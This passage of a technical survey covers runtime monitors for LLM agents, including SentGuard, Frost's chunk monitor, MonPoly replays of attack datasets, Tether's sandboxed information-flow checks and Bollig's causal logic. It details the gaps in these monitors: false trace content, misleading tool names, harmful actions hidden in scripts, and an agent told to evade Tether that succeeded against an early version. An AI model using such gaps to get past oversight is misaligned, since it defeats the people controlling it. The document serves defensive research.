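A monitor can delay text more easily than tool calls because a model does not need a response from the user to write its next sentence. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks each sentence with a classifier while the model writes the next one, and shows the user only sentences that have passed. It detected 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe ones.

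Frost (2026), in *Withholding the Completing Chunk*, replaces the classifier with exact patterns. Each rule consists of two patterns, and an answer breaks the rule once both have appeared. The text arrives in chunks, and the monitor checks each one before releasing it. In Frost's example, the patterns are the whole words "color" and "shape":

| New chunk | Text so far | "color" found | "shape" found | Action |
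|---|---|---|---|---|
| color | color | yes, for now | no | release |
| s | colors | no | no | release |
| color | colors color | yes | no | release |
| shape | colors color shape | yes | yes, for now | withhold |

The monitor stores the state of an automaton for each pattern, so it does not have to reread the whole text. Frost proves that the monitor makes the same decision after every chunk as a program that rereads everything. Tests of the Python and TypeScript versions on 101,653 cases found no differences. Frost is the chief technology officer of the company whose product uses this monitor.

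The guarantee applies to the text visible at the end of each chunk. If the last chunk had been "shapes", the monitor would have released it, because "shape" does not occur as a whole word. But if "shape" arrives in one chunk and the "s" would have come in the next, the monitor stops the answer before the "s" arrives. It is therefore not transparent for complete answers. Waiting for the whole answer would avoid this error, but the user would see nothing until the model had finished.

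## Late 2026: what an agent's recorded trace shows and what it misses

Ray's theorem about gates assumes that the gate has an accurate history of the agent's calls and correct facts about them. Several studies from 2026 show that this assumption can easily fail. Recorded traces often lack the approvals and times that a policy refers to, a single command may do things that its text doesn't reveal, and agents running in parallel have no common order of events. Even with a perfect trace, the formula may not express the written rule.

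### Five general rules on recorded runs

Most agent monitors rely on rules written for one application. In October, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested how far five general rules would go. Each requires an approval before one type of risky action:

- deleting or cancelling something;
- switching off a protection;
- paying or transferring money;
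- sending data to others;
- changing a setting or operating a device.

They wrote the rules in metric first-order temporal logic, the language of the MonPoly tool. The first is G ∀x (destructive(x) → O approved(x)).

The researchers ran no agents. They replayed runs that other groups had already published, including AgentDojo and STAC, a set of 483 recorded attacks that each consist of several tool calls and end in a harmful one. The replay had three steps:

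1. A program sorts each tool call by keywords in the tool's name. For instance, "delete" marks a destructive action and "confirm" marks an approval.
2. The program writes these events to a log and drops all other calls, such as searches.
3. MonPoly checks the log, and the researchers compare its alarms with the labels in the original data.

In one STAC run, the agent searches a database, reads an entry, calls a tool named "confirm_for_deletion" and deletes the entry. The tool's name made the call count as an approval, whether or not a person had agreed to anything. The log therefore contains only an approval followed by a destructive action, and MonPoly raises no alarm. This is a miss because STAC contains only attacks.

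The overall results, including those on a third set called R-Judge, were:

| Recorded runs | Attacks or unsafe runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| STAC | 347 of 483 (71.8%) | the set contains none |
| AgentDojo, successful attacks on GPT-4o | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| R-Judge | 71 of 301 (23.6%) | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

The detection rate on R-Judge is low because most of its unsafe runs do harm through what the agent writes, such as bad advice, and the rules ignore the meaning of text. Three other programs, one of them with a computer-checked algorithm, flagged the same number of STAC runs as MonPoly, so MonPoly itself was not a source of error.

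In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, the first alarm came before the final harmful call, and in another 17.7% it came at that call. A monitor could have intervened in time in these cases, but a replay cannot show what the agent would have done next if it had been blocked.

### Why the rules detected only types of action

AgentDojo's runs contain no approvals, so the condition "once approved" is never true and the rules reduce to "flag every payment", "flag every deletion" and so on. A list of keywords would have given the same verdicts without temporal logic.

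This explains the false alarms. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, where paying people is the agent's job, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs. In the travel tasks, which involve few payments or messages, they flagged 16.5% of successful attacks and 11.1% of harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues consider the general rules suitable for choosing runs for a person to review, but not for blocking.

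Better record-keeping alone would not have supplied the approvals. An AgentDojo user sends one message at the start and never gets a chance to approve anything. STAC users send 2.6 messages on average, but the researchers found an approval before the harmful step in only 3 of the 483 runs. For comparison, they examined 1,980 recorded runs from tau-bench, whose policies require the agent to ask before it changes anything. Users sent about seven messages per run and gave permission before a change in 52.5% of runs. But tau-bench does not label attacks, so it cannot show how many attacks the rules would catch.

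None of the three attack sets records times either. To test rules with time limits, Kekatos and colleagues had to write their own logs. One rule allows the agent to export data only if the user has consented within the last 24 hours:

| Hour | Event | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | consent | none needed |
| 12 | export | allowed |
| 48 | export | violation, because the consent is 48 hours old |
| 50 | consent | none needed |
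| 60 | export | allowed |

The three exports differ only in the time since the last consent. The log is invented, so it provides no evidence about how often real agents would break such a rule.

Sorting tools by name also caused errors. The first keyword list included "ack", for acknowledgements, so the program counted inviting a user to Slack as an approval and raised no more alarms in that run. After the researchers fixed this and a similar mistake, detection on AgentDojo rose from 61.6% to 70.1%. Under other plausible ways of sorting the tools, detection ranged from 69.0% to 79.9% and false alarms from 26.0% to 43.9%.

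### Rules that use data from earlier events

AgentDojo's traces do contain some useful history, such as earlier payments. Kekatos and colleagues used it for a narrower rule that flags a transfer to p only if p has not appeared in the account's earlier records:

transfer(p) ∧ ¬O known_payee(p)

One rule allows payments to a regular supplier but raises an alarm when a payment goes to a new account. A similar rule flags emails to people who are not in the user's contacts or calendar.

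| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| any payment | 79.2% | 11 of 25 (44.0%) |
| payment to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 6 of 25 (24.0%) |
| any data sent to others | 42.5% | 7 of 46 (15.2%) |
| email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 5 of 46 (10.9%) |

The payee rule is narrower, so it can only remove alarms. It removed nearly half of the false alarms and about an eighth of the correct ones. There were few harmless runs with GPT-4o, but the pattern held for other models. Across 700 harmless banking runs, the payee rule removed 75 false alarms.

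These rules depend on the trace being true, but outsiders write some of the text in it. The researchers found that false content could make the monitor accept an unknown payee as known. They then tied each fact to its source, so that the monitor accepted a payee as known only if the name came from the response to a lookup that the agent itself had made. In their tests this solved the problem without changing the figures in the table, though the tool that answers the lookup must still be trustworthy. Both versions of the rule give the same verdicts on traces without false content, so a test without an adversary can't show which version is reliable.

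### A fuller record of each event

Kekatos and colleagues propose that future test sets record twelve fields for every event:

| Fields | What a rule can then refer to |
|---|---|
| tool, action | the type of action |
| actor, object, recipient | who acts, on what, and for whom |
| approval number | which approval covers which action |
| time, session number | deadlines, and whether a fact is older than the current session |
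| state before, state after | what the action changed |
| source, trust domain | where a fact came from and who controls that place |

Existing trace datasets record the tool and the action. STAC and AgentDojo also record the recipient or the object in about a third to a half of runs. The researchers expect the missing fields to be easy to record, because the runtime has the information when the agent calls a tool. But when a call runs a script, the runtime has the script's name and arguments but may lack information about what the script will do.

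### Tether: observing what a command does

VIGIL missed a deletion for this reason. A monitor that reads only the text of commands cannot meet Anderson's requirement to check every access. In November, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, presented a monitor that first runs each command in isolation and then judges its observed effects. The researchers work at Google DeepMind, Google and two American universities. Tether handles a command in five steps:

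1. It starts the command in a temporary layer on top of the file system. The command can read the real files, but its changes stay in the layer.
2. It records the command's system calls, while a local proxy holds back each outgoing network request.
3. A component called Isolate translates the system calls and requests into events of 11 types, such as *read*, *copy* and *upload*.
4. A monitor written in Lean checks these events against the policy.
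5. If the policy permits all of them, Tether applies the changes to the real files. Otherwise it discards them.

The proxy releases a request as soon as the policy permits the events so far. If Tether rejects a later part of the same command, it can discard the changes to files but cannot take back a message already sent. Cordon also uses a shadow copy, but it decides on a whole task at once. Tether decides after each command, so the agent sees the real result before it chooses the next command.

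The monitor's memory consists mainly of labels. Each file has a confidentiality level, from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret. The agent has a level too, which reflects everything it has read. In simplified form, the levels change as follows:

- When the agent reads a file, its level rises to that of the file, unless it is already higher.
- When the agent writes to a file, the file's level rises to that of the agent, unless it is already higher.
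- When a command copies a file directly, the copy takes the level of the original, and the agent's own level stays the same.

In the paper's main example, a company's inventory is Sensitive and a status report is Public. The user lets the agent upload public files to an outside website but wants the inventory to stay inside the company.

| Command | Inferred event | Report's level afterwards | Decision |
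|---|---|---|---|
| upload the report | upload | Public | allow |
| copy the inventory over the report | copy | Sensitive | allow |
| upload the report | upload | Sensitive | deny |

The first and third commands are identical, so a monitor that examined each command separately would have to treat them alike. Tether denies the third because the report's label has changed. If the data had passed through other files, the label would have followed it and the same rule would apply.

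A monitor that keeps a log of events but no labels has to find the chain of copies in the log. Sistla and colleagues compare Tether with Dogwood, a temporal rule language from Amazon. Dogwood has no recursion, so it needs a separate pattern for each sequence of copying operations. With m kinds of operation and chains of up to k copies, that makes m + m² + … + mᵏ patterns, or 39 when m and k are both three. A single broad rule could block every file written after somebody read the inventory, but it would also block harmless reports.

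System calls show which files a program read and wrote, but not which data ended up where. If a program reads one file and later writes another, Tether treats the data as possibly having passed between them. Its rule is therefore stricter than the one the user has in mind, which causes false alarms. For example, a search through the whole disk opens secret files, so Tether treats the agent as having read them even if nothing from them appears in the results. Sistla and colleagues also note that Tether, like Schneider's monitors, cannot guarantee the complete absence of information flow.

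### What Tether's Lean proofs cover

The policy language is part of Lean, so the monitor executes the same policy that the proofs are about. Some proofs hold for every policy. They show, for example, that adding a permissive rule never overrides another rule's denial, that the order of the rules makes no difference, and that a denied event leaves the labels unchanged.

Other proofs concern the particular policy used in the tests, which has 24 rules and many exceptions. Sistla and colleagues state seven short requirements and prove that the policy guarantees them for every starting state and every finite sequence of permitted events. Among them are:

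- Secret data never reaches the agent, provided the agent starts without any.
- Secret data never leaves the local machine.
- Once the agent has read Sensitive, Secret or untrusted data, it cannot obtain administrator rights.

A language model drafts such proofs, and Lean checks them. If a requirement does not hold, the model looks for a sequence of events that violates it.

The proofs assume that Isolate infers the right events. If it overlooks a copy, the label is wrong and every later decision may be wrong too. The guarantee also relies on the operating system, the tracing tool, the temporary layer and the proxy. To test Isolate, the researchers generated random sequences of file operations, ran them as real commands, and compared the resulting labels with the correct ones. They also told an agent to get around the monitor in ten tasks. The agent succeeded in 40% of attempts against an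 early version and in none against the third version, after the researchers had fixed the gaps these tests exposed.

### What counts as "in scope"

For the main evaluation, Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from MonitoringBenchHonest (system administration) and LinuxArena (software engineering). They compared Tether with Auto Mode, the monitor in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. Auto Mode uses a language model, here Claude Sonnet 5, to review proposed commands. In one setting, Auto Mode also received Tether's policy as text.

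| Monitor | Harmful runs blocked, of 344 | Harmless runs blocked, of 1,590 |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 (100%) | 74 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode | 315 (91.6%) | 155 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode with Tether's policy | 307 (89.2%) | 55 (3.5%) |

Auto Mode missed harmful actions inside scripts because its model could not recognise them from the command line. The results were closer on LinuxArena alone, where Auto Mode, given the policy as text, blocked 143 of 145 harmful runs and only 1.7% of harmless ones. Tether blocked all 145 harmful runs and 5.0% of harmless ones.

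Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 50 were for unrequested edits to protected system files, and 7 were for requests to websites that the task did not mention. An operator might want to know about these. The other 17 came from commands that opened confidential files, such as searches of the whole disk.

The 100% applies only to runs that Tether can model. The researchers excluded runs they could not replay, for instance because they could not imitate an outside service. They also excluded runs with background processes or database queries, whose effects Tether doesn't trace. Finally, they excluded runs in which the harm lies purely in the meaning of what the agent writes, such as bad code in a file it is allowed to edit.

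These exclusions are large. The researchers count 28.2% of runs in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% in LinuxArena as requiring somebody to judge content, which no formal monitor can do. A further 36.3% and 71.5%, respectively, involve background processes or databases. Tether can detect commands that use these and block them or ask the user, but it would also stop harmless work that needs them.

A language model revised the policy over several rounds, using benchmark runs to find rules that needed improvement, so the policy was not independent of the test data either. On new tasks, Tether might raise more false alarms or miss some attacks.

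### Agents that run in parallel

Tether follows one agent, whose commands have a definite order. When several agents work at once and exchange messages, an agent may have to make a decision without being able to know about an event that has already happened. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) defines rules that refer only to what the deciding agent can know.

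In Bollig's example, one agent tests a change to a program, another checks it for security problems, and a third, the committer, decides whether to merge it into the main version. The committer may merge only if the tests have passed, the security check has found nothing critical, and both results concern the current version of the change. Suppose the security check is clear, and the tester first reports a pass but then finds a failure:

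| Event | Tester's latest status known to the committer | Does the test condition hold? |
|---|---|---|
| the committer receives the report of the pass | passed | yes |
| the tester finds a failure and sends a second report | passed | yes |
| the committer receives the proposal to merge and decides | passed | yes, so it merges |
| the committer receives the second report | failed | no |

A log sorted by time would show the failure before the merge, so a monitor reading that log would report a violation. But information about the failure could not have reached the committer by the time it decided to merge.

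Bollig's logic replaces the order of the log with *causal order*. One event precedes another if the same agent performed it earlier, if it is the sending of a message and the other is the receipt, or if a chain of such steps connects them. In the table, the failure and the merge have no causal order. The formula @A(φ) means that φ holds at the latest event of agent A that causally precedes the present one or is the present one, and @A.x is the value of x at that event. The condition on the tests is:

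@Tester.version = version ∧ @Tester((status ≠ failed ∧ status ≠ pending) S status = passed)

The operator S stands for "since". The second half requires that the tests passed at some point and that the tester has neither reported a failure nor started a new round since then.

The agents can evaluate the formulas without a central monitor. For every other agent, each agent stores the number of events it knows about and the values of the relevant formulas at the latest one. It attaches this information to every message it sends. The recipient compares the counts and copies only what is newer than its own information, so a late message cannot overwrite newer facts. Bollig proves that the value each agent computes always agrees with the formula's definition, and gives a formal version of the proof in Lean.

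The theorem guarantees that the committer decides correctly given what it knows, but the merged program still contains the failure. A designer could make the committer request a final report before merging, although this would not help if the tester found the failure after sending that report.

The monitor adds little overhead for a few agents. In the code review example, it needs at most 0.07 milliseconds per event and adds 1.2 kilobytes to each message. In a separate test with a fixed formula, the added data grew from 1.1 kilobytes with 2 agents to 17 kilobytes with 32.

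### From a written rule to a formula

A monitor can enforce a formula perfectly and still allow what the written policy forbids. Suppose the policy says that every refund needs its own approval. A plausible translation is ¬refund U approve, but this formula only restricts what happens before the first approval. A better one is

G(refund → Y(¬refund S approve))

where Y means "at the previous event". It requires an approval since the last refund. On the trace "approve, refund, refund", the first formula is true and the second is false. Both are well-formed, so a syntax check would not detect the mistake.

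In *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (August 2026), Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and named translation as the main bottleneck for formal guarantees about agents. They report that language models write valid LTL syntax in more than 90% of cases, but on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into another language, PDDL, had the right meaning.

The lower figure comes from a study unrelated to monitoring. In *Planetarium*, Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) asked models to translate descriptions of planning problems, such as rearranging blocks into towers, into PDDL. A PDDL problem lists objects, a starting situation and a goal, and a planning program then searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, produced valid syntax in 96.1% of cases and a solvable problem in 94.4%, but the correct problem in only 24.8%. The researchers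 checked correctness by converting each translation and the correct answer into graphs and testing whether the graphs matched.

The gap between 94.4% and 24.8% is a good reason not to trust a translation just because a tool accepts it. But the 24.8% is not an error rate for agent policies, because the goals in these problems describe a final situation, not an order of events, and current models are much stronger than GPT-4o. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as very low for seven of their nine main claims. When three of these researchers later rechecked the selection of studies, they agreed that three papers on translation into LTL did not concern agents.

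One of those papers, *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), divides the work between a model and an ordinary program. The model breaks a requirement into basic statements and the relations between them, and the program uses fixed rules to assemble the formula. This prevents assembly mistakes, but the model can still misread the requirement. According to Dantas and colleagues, the method reduces errors of meaning but doesn't eliminate them.

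Bollig reports a small test with a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which wrote agent workflows with causal conditions from short descriptions. All six attempts ended with a correct condition. In one, the model first placed "since" outside the @ operator, so the condition referred to the wrong agent's history. The formula was valid, but tests the model had written for itself exposed the error. The final version gave the right answer for all 27 possible sequences of three status updates.

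Tests on short traces would also catch the refund mistake if someone thought to include a second refund. Tether's proofs offer another check, in which Lean establishes that the rules imply seven short requirements. A person can review these more easily than 24 rules with exceptions, but the proof will not reveal a wrong or missing requirement.
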